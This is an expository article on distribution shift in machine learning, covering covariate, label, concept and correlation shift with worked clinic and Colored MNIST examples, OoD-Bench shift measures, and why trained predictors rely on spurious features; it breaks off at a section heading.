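# Correlation shift and mechanism change in machine learning

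## How data distributions change between training and use

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system learned from and the data it is later used on. *Machine Learning Q and AI*, a practitioner's handbook, lists it among the most common problems in deploying such systems. Some shifts change only which cases appear. In a *correlation shift*, a feature that was associated with one outcome becomes less strongly associated with it, or becomes associated with a different one. This can result from a *mechanism change*, which is a change in the process that produces the outcome, but it can also have other causes. Telling these shifts apart requires some knowledge of probability and causation.

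### Predictors and joint distributions

A predictor is a function that takes recorded information about a case, the input X, and returns a guess about something not yet known, the target Y. X may be one measurement, a row of a hospital record or all the pixels of a photograph, and its components are its features. Y may be a diagnosis, a price or the word "cat". To build a predictor, a developer collects n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) with both parts filled in, chooses a loss function ℓ that gives the cost of guessing f(x) when the truth is y, and looks for the function f that minimises the average

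(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, so ordinary training is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Developers minimise it as a stand-in for the *risk*, the expected loss over the whole population. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers typically cannot compute the risk because they never have data on the whole population.

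ERM assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from a single *joint distribution* P(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and target. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this the fundamental assumption behind most machine learning. If it held, the problem they study, estimating how common a class is in new data, would be trivial, because one could simply report the class's share of the training set.

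An *environment* is one source of data with its own joint distribution, such as a hospital, a state or a year. To describe how two environments differ, it helps to split the joint distribution into factors, and there are two ways to do it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

The joint distribution of inputs X and targets Y can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), which a predictor tries to estimate, is how likely each target is given the input. P(Y) is how common each target is, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with that target. Both factorizations are always valid, whatever the causal relationship between X and Y.

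### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the example of a system trained to recognise opinions in posts from one social media platform and then used on posts from another. A given post probably expresses the same opinion on either platform, but the mix of posts differs.

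Under *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Damke and Hüllermeier give the example of a model trained on a medical study that recruits equal numbers of infected and healthy people, then used on the general population. Infected people have the same distribution of features in both groups, but they make up a smaller share of the general population.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X). For example, Zhang and colleagues note that the right name for the same soft drink varies across the United States.

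The quantities in these definitions can change together, even though the definitions sound as if only one changes at a time. Suppose a clinic records whether each patient has a fever (X) and later whether the patient had influenza (Y). The figures are invented.

| | Flu | No flu | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No fever | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

ERM on this table yields a rule that predicts flu if the patient has a fever and no flu otherwise. The rule is correct for 920 out of 1,000 patients.

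Three other clinics adopt the model. At the first, an epidemic has raised the share of patients with flu to half, but flu causes fever just as often as before. At the second, a nurse on the telephone turns away many callers without a fever, so half of the patients who arrive have one. The third sees the same kind of patients as the original clinic but records flu only after a positive laboratory test. This excludes three in eight of the cases the original clinic would have counted, both among patients with fever and among those without.

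| Clinic | Fever, P(X) | Flu, P(Y) | Flu among the feverish | Flu among the rest | Fever among flu cases | Fever among the rest | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% | 92% |
| Epidemic | 42.5% | 50% | 94% | 17% | 80% | 5% | 87.5% |
| Telephone screening | 50% | 42.5% | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% | 87.5% |
| Laboratory test | 20% | 12.5% | 50% | 3% | 80% | 11% | 87.5% |

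The epidemic is a label shift by construction, so P(X|Y), the probability of fever given whether a patient has flu, stays the same. But the share of patients with fever, P(X), more than doubles, and the probability that a patient with fever has flu, P(Y|X), rises from 80% to 94%. González and colleagues explain that with two classes, a change in P(Y) has to change P(X) unless the inputs have the same distribution in both classes, in which case they can't help predict the class. The change in P(Y|X) follows from Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X).

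Conversely, telephone screening is a covariate shift that also changes P(Y) and P(X|Y). The laboratory test doesn't change anyone's temperature, but it does change P(Y) and the share of patients without recorded flu who have a fever.

Naming a shift means assuming that something stays fixed, but the name doesn't describe everything that changes. The same shift can also fit two names. If every flu patient had a fever and nobody else did, an epidemic would change the rate of fever, P(X), and the rate of flu, P(Y), but not P(Y|X) or P(X|Y). It would therefore count as both covariate shift and label shift. González and colleagues rule out this overlap by requiring P(X|Y) to change under covariate shift, while Zhang and colleagues accept it.

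### What depends on the assumption

The choice of assumption matters when the targets in the new environment are missing, as they usually are when someone wants a prediction. If 42.5% of patients at another clinic have a fever and none have been diagnosed yet, the two assumptions give different estimates of how many have flu. Under label shift, the fever rate is still 80% among flu patients and 5% among others, so the share p with flu satisfies 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.425, and p is 50%. Under covariate shift, the flu rate is still 80% among patients with a fever and 5% among the rest, so about 37% of all patients have flu. Both answers are consistent with the observed fever rate. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, the two shifts can't be distinguished from the data alone.

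Tasche (2026) notes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that meaningful prediction without target labels is not feasible unless we assume something about how the distribution changes. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which every "cat" label becomes "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone.

When the assumption is correct, however, a developer can adjust for the shift. Under covariate shift, they can weight each training example by its input's probability in the new environment divided by its probability in the old one. To make the original table match the clinic with telephone screening exactly, the developer would count each feverish patient 2.5 times and each other patient 0.625 times.

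This fails where a new input never occurred in training, because the ratio is infinite. Zhang and colleagues describe a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons, which may be close to that situation. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the trouble goes deeper than missing data. Where an environment never produces an input, its distribution does not determine P(Y|X) there, and any value is as good as another. Comparing P(Y|X) between two environments therefore makes sense only on their *overlap*, the range of input values that occur in both. (Chen and Xia's own solution is to compare nearby inputs instead of identical ones, which gives a well-defined number but answers a somewhat different question.)

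In practice, covariate shift and label shift can also occur together. If a clinic introduces telephone screening during an epidemic, for example, both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can change. Tasche calls this combination factorizable joint shift when the ratio of the new joint probability of x and y to the old one is a function of x multiplied by a function of y. This assumption is more plausible than either shift alone, but it is also weaker, and without target labels it is not enough to determine what changed.

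### Causes and causal graphs

Which assumption is plausible depends largely on whether X causes Y or Y causes X. A *causal graph* is a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts prediction problems by the direction of the arrow between X and Y. It treats credit card fraud detection as a problem where the arrow runs from X to Y, because the customer's behaviour determines the label, and medical diagnosis as one where the arrow runs from Y to X, because the disease produces the symptoms. Zhang and colleagues regard covariate shift as the natural assumption when X causes Y, and label shift when Y causes X.

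This is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Flu causes fever, yet telephone screening did not change P(Y|X), because the nurse selected patients only on temperature. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for problems where X causes Y, which excludes this case, but the definition above has no such restriction.

X and Y can also be correlated when neither causes the other, because they share a *common cause*. Zhang and colleagues recall a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as healthy controls. If age affects both hormone levels and disease risk, the graph has arrows from age to each but none between them, and hormone levels still predict the disease. The startup's sampling made this correlation far stronger, because the sick men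 were old and the controls were young. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly but be of little use on actual patients.

Zhang and colleagues classify this as covariate shift, which seems doubtful. The company recruited the sick and the healthy separately, so the proportion of sick men at any given hormone level almost certainly differed between its sample and real patients, which is a change in P(Y|X).

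### Rival meanings of "concept shift"

Whether the startup's problem counts as concept shift depends on the definition used. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terms in 2012. They found that some authors used "concept shift" or "concept drift" for changes in class definitions, while others used different names for either any change in P(Y|X) or a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed. They defined concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed when X causes Y, and as a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed when Y causes X. They set aside cases where both the conditional and marginal distributions change, calling them rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. It is hard to believe that such cases are rarer, since two hospitals seldom admit the same mix of patients.

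Many authors still require P(X) to stay fixed, including Damke and Hüllermeier, and Pham, Premkumar and colleagues in *Time to Retrain?* (2024). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also require this. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) does not, and Chen and Xia treat covariate and concept shift as two parts of one change that can occur together. González and colleagues mention a virus that mutates and produces new symptoms, which would change P(X) as well, but they exclude such cases, reasoning that nothing would stay constant for a learner to rely on.

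Researchers who work on data streams define concept drift most broadly. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, use the term for any change in the joint distribution, with "virtual drift" for changes in P(X) and "real drift" for changes in P(Y|X). All three new clinics have drifted in this sense. A University of Pennsylvania lecture note on distribution shift instead links concept shift to a change in the mechanism that connects features to the label. That is a claim about causes and is much harder to check.

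This confusion has practical consequences. Pham and colleagues point out that many methods advertised as detectors of concept drift monitor only P(X), assuming that P(X) and P(Y|X) usually change together. Such a detector would miss the change at the clinic with the laboratory test, where the same patients arrive with the same temperatures, but a fever, once a strong sign of flu, now indicates only a 50% chance of it.

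From here on, *concept shift* means any change in P(Y|X) for the recorded inputs, on the overlap, whatever caused it and whether or not P(X) changes too. The epidemic clinic therefore has both a label shift and a concept shift. Anyone with enough labelled data from both environments can check for a concept shift without knowing its cause, but finding one doesn't identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues imagine a lender who notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts using footwear to decide who gets a loan. Applicants find out and all buy Oxfords. The repayment rate among people in Oxfords then falls, which is a concept shift even though the definition of repayment hasn't changed and nobody has become less able to repay.

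The accuracy column of the clinic table doesn't show why the rule does worse at the new clinics. Accuracy drops from 92% to exactly 87.5% at all three, at one because flu is more common, at another because the clinic sees different patients, and at the third because "flu" has a new definition. Retraining wouldn't reveal the cause either, because no rule based on fever alone does better at any of the three.

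## What a correlation shift is

The clinics recorded only one feature. A correlation shift is easier to see with two features, when only one of them keeps the same relation to the target across environments.

### Coloured digits

The standard example is Colored MNIST, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues made in 2019 from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), they gave digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. Finally, they coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label after flipping (red for 1, green for 0) in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

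The running example is a simplified version with one training environment. The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The shape S is 1 for digits from 5 up and 0 for the rest, and it matches the label with probability 0.75 in both training and testing. The colour C is 1 for red and 0 for green, and it matches the label with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing. Among images with the same label, shape and colour are independent.

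Bayes' rule then gives the probability of label 1 for any image. For a red digit from 5 up in training, it is

(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.675 / 0.7 ≈ 0.964.

| Shape S | Colour C | Share of images, training | Share of images, testing | Chance of label 1, training | Chance of label 1, testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (red) | 35% | 15% | 0.964 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 (green) | 15% | 35% | 0.25 | 0.964 |
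| 0 | 1 (red) | 15% | 35% | 0.75 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 0 (green) | 35% | 15% | 0.036 | 0.75 |

For the higher digits, 0.964 and 0.25 change places. For the lower digits, 0.75 and 0.036 do.

Monitoring each input separately would not reveal the shift, because half of the images are red and half show a higher digit in both environments. The inputs differ only in how often shape and colour agree, which falls from 70% of training images to 30% of test images. If colour were the only input, P(X) would not change, but the probability that a red image has label 1 would fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

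Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, a benchmark for predictors that work on graphs, explain that a new spurious correlation inevitably changes the input distribution, P(X), because tying a feature to the label also ties it to every other feature correlated with the label. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2025) nevertheless defines correlation shift with P(X) held fixed. Under that definition, Colored MNIST would qualify only if colour were the predictor's only input.

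### The same flip without label noise

Now suppose that nobody flips any labels, so shape always matches the label. Colour still matches the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. The probability of label 1 is now 1 for every higher digit and 0 for every lower one, whatever the colour or environment. All four combinations of shape and colour occur in both environments, so we can compare P(Y|X) for each combination, and it is the same in both. The same change in colour is therefore a covariate shift in this case.

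Ahuja, Wang and colleagues built this version alongside the original in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020). They picked a colour for each digit at random, then kept the coloured image with a probability that depended on whether colour and label matched. Colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images in their three environments, as in the original. They prove that, under their assumptions, ordinary training with unlimited data learns the right predictor in the covariate-shift case, but keeps using the unstable feature when that feature is an effect of the label, as colour is in the original.

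| Version | Colour matches label | Distribution of inputs | Label given inputs | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, shape and colour as inputs | 90% → 10% | changes | changes | concept shift |
| Original, colour as the only input | 90% → 10% | unchanged | changes | concept shift |
| No label noise, shape and colour as inputs | 90% → 10% | changes | unchanged | covariate shift |

A correlation shift can be either a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on how much information the other inputs carry about the target. "Correlation shift" describes a change in how one feature relates to the target, while the other two terms describe changes involving the whole recorded input.

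Authors often put all correlation shifts in one category anyway. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses Colored MNIST as its example of concept shift, and Gui and colleagues also classify it as concept shift. But they also assume that some of the inputs fully determine the label. If that is true, P(Y|X) cannot change, and the "concept shifts" in their benchmark are covariate shifts by their own definition. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats correlation shift as a "latent shift", in which an unrecorded variable drives both the feature and the label. That fits the startup with the blood test, where age drove both, but in the original Colored MNIST the label itself determines the colour.

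### Rival definitions

In *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) define correlation shift as a change in P(Z|Y), where Z is the spurious feature, while P(Y) and P(X|Y, Z) stay the same in both environments. In the running example, red images with label 1 look the same in training and testing, but there are fewer of them in testing. Fixing P(Y) excludes label shift, and the definition needs no causal graph. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) also look for a change in P(Z|Y), but only over values of Z that occur in both environments.

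Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, have a different purpose. Their Z is a group attribute such as gender or race, and they say that a correlation shift has occurred whenever the Pearson correlation between Z and the label differs between two datasets. When both are binary, this is

ρ = [P(Y=1, Z=1) P(Y=0, Z=0) − P(Y=1, Z=0) P(Y=0, Z=1)] / √[P(Y=1) P(Y=0) P(Z=1) P(Z=0)].

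With colour as Z, ρ goes from 0.8 to −0.8. ρ limits how fair an accurate predictor can be. Demographic parity, a common fairness standard, requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other have label 1, a perfectly accurate predictor misses parity by 80 percentage points. If a developer balances accuracy against parity using data like these, that balance will be wrong once the correlation weakens.

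Roh and colleagues show that if P(Y) and P(Z) stay fixed, ρ is proportional to P(Y=1|Z=1) − P(Y=1|Z=0). So all these definitions agree for two colours and fixed proportions, but they can differ in other cases. Taken literally, the term "correlation shift" covers the clinic with telephone screening, where ρ between fever and flu rises from 0.750 to 0.759 because more of the patients have fevers, even though a fever indicates flu exactly as often as before.

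The definitions based on P(Z|Y) have a similar problem once a feature has three values. Suppose that in both environments, 90% of red images, 10% of green images and 50% of blue images have label 1. Blue images make up 20% of the first environment and 80% of the second, and the rest are split evenly between red and green. P(Y) stays at one half, but the share of label-1 images that are red drops from 72% to 18%, so P(Z|Y), the quantity Yi and colleagues use, changes. It seems better to call this a covariate shift in colour. Here, a correlation shift will mean that P(Y|Z) changes at some value of Z that occurs in both environments, after reweighting to remove any difference in P(Y).

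A correlation shift can also involve a combination of features, even when one of them is uncorrelated with the label on its own. Ahuja and colleagues made another version of Colored MNIST in which colour depends on whether the label was flipped, not on the label itself. If both groups of digits are equally common, colour alone carries no information about the label in any environment, so ρ is zero throughout and checking colour against the label would not reveal the shift. Yet colour is very useful in combination with shape, because it helps predict whether the shape indicates the right label. Disagreement between colour and shape predicts label 1, and agreement predicts label 0, with 90% and 80% accuracy in the training environments and 10% in the test environment. Disagreement is therefore related to the label in the same way that colour was in the original dataset. Ordinary training reached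 an error of about 0.7 on the test images, which is worse than random guessing.

### Two measures

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, wanted numbers that would apply to any labelled dataset. They divide the features behind an image into those that determine the label and those that don't, and look only at the latter. Write p for probabilities in training and q for probabilities in testing. Let A be the set of feature values z that occur in only one environment, and B the set that occur in both. Then

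diversity shift = ½ ∫_A |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_B √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

For a feature with discrete values, such as colour, the integrals are sums. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The square root reduces the weight of values that are rare in either environment. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas would be reasonable.

Colour in the running example takes two values, each with probability 0.5 in both environments, so the square root is 0.5. For red images, the probability of label 1 differs by 0.8 between environments and so does the probability of label 0, which makes 1.6. The same holds for green. The correlation shift is therefore

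½ (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8,

and the diversity shift is 0. Removing the label noise changes neither number, because colour and label are distributed together exactly as before.

If every test digit were blue instead, no colour would occur in both environments, so the diversity shift would be ½ (1 + 1) = 1 and the correlation shift would be 0.

Whether values overlap depends on which features are compared. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) uses a noise-free Colored MNIST and varies the correlation between colour and label in steps, from always matching to never matching. When those two extremes are compared, the formula gives a correlation shift of 1 for colour. But no combination of shape and colour occurs at both extremes, so the whole difference for the combined feature is diversity shift.

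### Estimating them from images

With real photographs nobody knows the relevant features in advance. Ye and colleagues get a neural network to find them:

1. Draw equal numbers of examples from both environments, with every label equally common in each. This takes care of label shift.
2. Train the network to guess which environment an example came from. Its first part condenses the image to eight numbers, and its second part guesses from those numbers and the label. The label is essential. A red digit is equally likely to come from either environment, but a red digit with label 1 comes from training nine times out of ten.
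3. Discard the second part and treat the eight numbers as the features z.
4. Estimate how densely the examples from each environment fill the space of features, both overall and for each label. The method is kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps.
5. Sample 10,000 points from the pooled features and split them by overlap. A point where either density is below 10⁻¹² counts towards diversity shift. A point where both exceed 0.0005 counts towards correlation shift, with Bayes' rule supplying p(y|z). Points in between count towards neither. Weighted averages over the points approximate the two integrals.

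To validate this, they made colour match the label at a rate of 0.1 in training and varied that rate in testing. They compared their estimates with two general measures of the distance between distributions. *Earth mover's distance* is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. *Maximum mean discrepancy* is the largest gap between a smooth function's averages over the two samples.

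| Test environment | Earth mover's distance | Maximum mean discrepancy | Estimated correlation shift | Estimated diversity shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour correlation flipped (0.9) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| No shift (0.1) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue added (0.1) | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

The general measures barely change when the correlation is flipped. Earth mover's distance is 0.06 with no shift and 0.08 after the flip. This is probably because the images as a set look much the same before and after, and most of the change is in which label goes with which colour. A fairer comparison would have applied the general measures to images and labels together, or to each label separately. A third measure, the Non-i.i.d. Index, rose from 0.39 to 1.40, but because it is a single number, it can't distinguish a flipped correlation from a new colour.

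At intermediate test rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the estimated correlation shifts were 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. The formula gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for colour, so the estimates are in the right order but 10 to 20% too low.

Colored MNIST is an easy test, however, because a network can easily detect the colour. Ye and colleagues also applied the estimator to two collections of real photographs that they arranged to contain a correlation shift. In CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, the target is blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. In NICO, the target is animal or vehicle and the spurious feature is the setting, such as snow or grass. They list the number of images in each group, so one can calculate the measure for the named feature directly by pooling the training environments.

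| Dataset | Spurious feature | Correlation shift from the counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | colour | 0.75 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | gender | 0.44 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | setting | 0.86 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |

The comparison is rough, since the network may use features other than the named one. Still, NICO has the largest shift by construction but the smallest estimate, possibly because the network had trouble learning to recognise settings from about 4,000 images. Ranking datasets by these estimates would be unwise.

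The estimates also depend on the network. On Colored MNIST, ResNet-18 produced values from 0.58 to 0.68 over five splits of the data. EfficientNet-b0 produced values from 0.16 to 0.77 after short training and from 0.82 to 0.98 after long training, although colour can account for at most 0.8. Some estimates of diversity shift exceed 1, the maximum its definition allows, and one reaches 2.68. Ye and colleagues argue that results converge for networks with enough capacity, but these figures are a reason for caution.

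They are on firmer ground when they use the measures for coarse sorting. PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, scores 0.81 for diversity shift and 0.00 for correlation shift, and the three datasets above show the opposite pattern. This sorting is the basis of their later comparison of training methods. (*NICO++*, a later benchmark, proposes a different pair of metrics, one for covariate shift and one for concept shift.)

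### The fixed labelling rule

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) objects that earlier theory on the effects of distribution shift required deterministic labels, which leaves out label noise and unrecorded common causes. The objection also applies to OoD-Bench, where Ye and colleagues assume that both environments share a fixed rule that assigns a label to every input. Under this assumption, P(Y|X) is the same in both environments wherever their inputs overlap, so every correlation shift is a covariate shift. Their leading example, the original Colored MNIST, violates the assumption because two identical red fives can have different labels.

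This causes at least one error. Ye and colleagues prove an upper bound on how often the network in step 2 can guess the environment correctly, which is 70% in the running example. But guessing "training" whenever colour matches the label is right 90% of the time. The proof covers guesses based on the image alone, and this restriction is harmless only if the image determines the label.

The measures can still be used when labels are noisy, because their formulas use only p(z), q(z) and the label probabilities given z. One can replace the fixed rule with the weaker assumption that label-determining features have the same probabilistic relation to the label everywhere. Shape satisfies this assumption in the running example, where its relation to the label stays constant at 0.75.

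The choice of z is harder to fix. The definition covers only features that don't determine the label, but the estimator uses whatever the network extracts. Ye and colleagues reply that a feature like shape would add almost nothing to the estimate, because its relation to the label is stable. That is true of shape alone but not of a mixture. If the eight numbers encode both shape and colour, the correlation shift in the noise-free version is 0, although colour by itself gives 0.8. In the original version the mixture gives 0.65. (That is close to the 0.67 that they estimated, which may be a coincidence, since only colour and label help to tell the environments apart.)

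Their reply also assumes that the labelling rule is the same in both environments, which the estimator can't test. ImageNet-V2 is a newer counterpart to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the two look almost identical to people. Ye and colleagues estimate a correlation shift of 0.49 between them and a diversity shift of only 0.01. They read this as a sign of spurious correlations that people can't see. But the estimate would also have been higher if the people who labelled the newer photographs had distinguished two breeds of dog slightly differently.

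## Why trained predictors rely on unstable features

A predictor trained on the coloured digits can depend on colour for two reasons. When the labels are noisy, colour improves predictions on the training data, so even the best possible predictor uses it. When the labels are clean, shape alone predicts them perfectly, but ordinary training often produces predictors that use colour anyway.

### When the unstable feature is worth using

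Code the label Y, the shape S and the colour C as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. The *log-odds* of label +1 are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of label −1. Both labels are equally common in the running example, and shape and colour are independent among images with the same label, so Bayes' rule reduces to a sum:

ln [P(Y=+1|S,C) / P(Y=−1|S,C)] = S ln(0.75/0.25) + C ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.10 S + 2.20 C.

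A red digit below 5 has log-odds of −1.10 + 2.20 = 1.10, which corresponds to the probability of 0.75 in the earlier table. Colour has twice the weight of shape, so the prediction always follows colour, and shape affects only how confident it is. The best predictor for the training data is therefore right 90% of the time in training, the same as one that uses colour alone, but only 10% of the time in testing, where the correct weight for colour is −2.20.

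More training data does not help, because it only brings the estimated weights closer to 1.10 and 2.20. A more reliable core feature would help. If shape matched the label 95% of the time, its weight would be ln 19 = 2.94, and the model would follow shape whenever shape and colour disagreed. As shape's reliability approaches 100%, its weight grows without limit and colour's influence on the prediction approaches zero.

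Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that many standard benchmarks are at that limit. In CelebA, for example, the hair determines whether the label is "blond", so gender adds no information. The best predictor for the training data ignores gender and would work just as well if the correlation between gender and blond hair changed. Ordinary training on a finite sample still tends to produce a predictor that relies on gender, which the first reason cannot explain.

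### Statistical skew

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why predictors rely on spurious features, using tasks that they made as easy as possible. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label, and the spurious feature takes only two values. The spurious feature points to the right label in most training examples, which are called *aligned*, and to the wrong label in the rest, which are called *conflicting*. They studied linear classifiers, which predict the label from the sign of a weighted sum of the features. They identified two causes and called the first *statistical skew*.

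It comes from gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. Take the digits without label noise, give shape the weight a and colour the weight b, and use the loss exp(−Y(aS + bC)). If a share p of the examples are aligned, and training starts from zero and proceeds in very small steps, then after time t

a + b = ln(1 + 2pt) and a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

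With p = 0.9, this gives:

| Training time t | Weight of shape, a | Weight of colour, b | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

At the start every example has the same loss, so nine examples push the weight of colour up for every one that pushes it down. Once the classifier fits the data, the loss and the corrections are tiny. The weight of colour never falls, but it matters less as the weight of shape grows like ln t, where t is training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the colour weight to the shape weight shrinks like 1/ln t in all their easy tasks without the second kind of skew, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

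The predictor classifies every digit in this toy example correctly because a is always larger than b. The leftover weight does harm when the shape is hard to read or the colour is more intense than it was in training.

If this account is right, repeating aligned examples should increase reliance on the spurious feature even though repetition adds no information. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this with 30,000 digit images. They made two copies of each, one with an aligned feature and one with a conflicting feature, then duplicated the aligned copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones by 10 to 1. A network trained on this set was more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than one trained on the balanced set. The same happened when they added coloured lines to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. But on CIFAR-10 even the network trained on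 balanced data was not fully robust, so skew is probably not the only reason neural networks rely on spurious features.

### Geometric skew

The second cause would remain even if training ran forever. An example's *margin* is the classifier's total multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The *max-margin* classifier is the one with the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. On data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, gradient descent with the usual losses eventually approaches this classifier. For the toy digits, the max-margin classifier is a = 1, b = 0, which ignores colour.

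Real images are less tidy. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the more digit images a classifier has to fit, the larger the weights it needs, perhaps because bigger samples contain more hard cases. That makes a shortcut economical. A classifier can use the spurious feature for the many aligned examples and fit the few conflicting ones with small weights on the core features. They call this *geometric skew*. Let r be the length of the weights needed to fit only the conflicting examples using core features, divided by the length needed to fit all examples that way. If the spurious feature is coded ±1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

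1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

Here w is the predictor's weight on the spurious feature, and r measures how hard the examples that conflict with that feature are to fit, relative to the whole dataset. If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. When w is close to 1, flipping the spurious feature reduces a margin of about 1 by about 2, so the prediction becomes wrong. When the conflicting examples are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r is 1 and w is 0.

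A similar experiment used records of people's habits and obesity levels instead of images. In the original data, public transport use was almost unrelated to obesity, and a max-margin classifier was perfectly accurate on the test set. A new classifier was then trained on a set selected so that the two were correlated, with 581 people who fit the correlation and 10 who went against it. It was right for 99.5% of the test cases that fit the correlation and 57.2% of those that went against it.

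Statistical and geometric skew need different remedies. Repeating the conflicting examples removes statistical skew but does not change the max-margin classifier, because the copies occupy the same points. Addressing geometric skew requires new conflicting examples, fewer aligned ones, or a different training objective.

### The pull towards large margins

Puli and colleagues pursue the last option. Most classifiers minimise *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true label. This loss keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident, so training keeps increasing margins.

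In one synthetic experiment, 1,000 training examples had a core feature equal to the label, a spurious feature that was ten times larger and matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 columns of random noise. A linear classifier reached 100% accuracy in training. On test data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, and it was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. The classifier had used the spurious feature for the examples where it matched the label and memorised the noise in the rest. A large feature needs only a small weight to produce a large margin. With many noise columns, the classifier can also memorise a few examples using weights that hardly affect its predictions on the others. It had fewer weights than there were training examples, so an oversized model did not cause the failure.

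If predictors rely on unstable features because training favours large margins, a loss that penalises overly large margins should reduce that reliance. Puli and colleagues tested four such losses by measuring *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and spurious feature, on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. Waterbirds contains pictures of land and water birds, usually against a matching background, and CivilComments contains online comments in which toxicity is correlated with mentions of demographic groups.

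| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Four margin-controlling losses |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

The improvement is consistent, although each figure averages only two runs. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because one of the four loss functions came from researchers with a different theory, in which learning one feature first reduces the gradient available for learning the others.

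### Large learning rates

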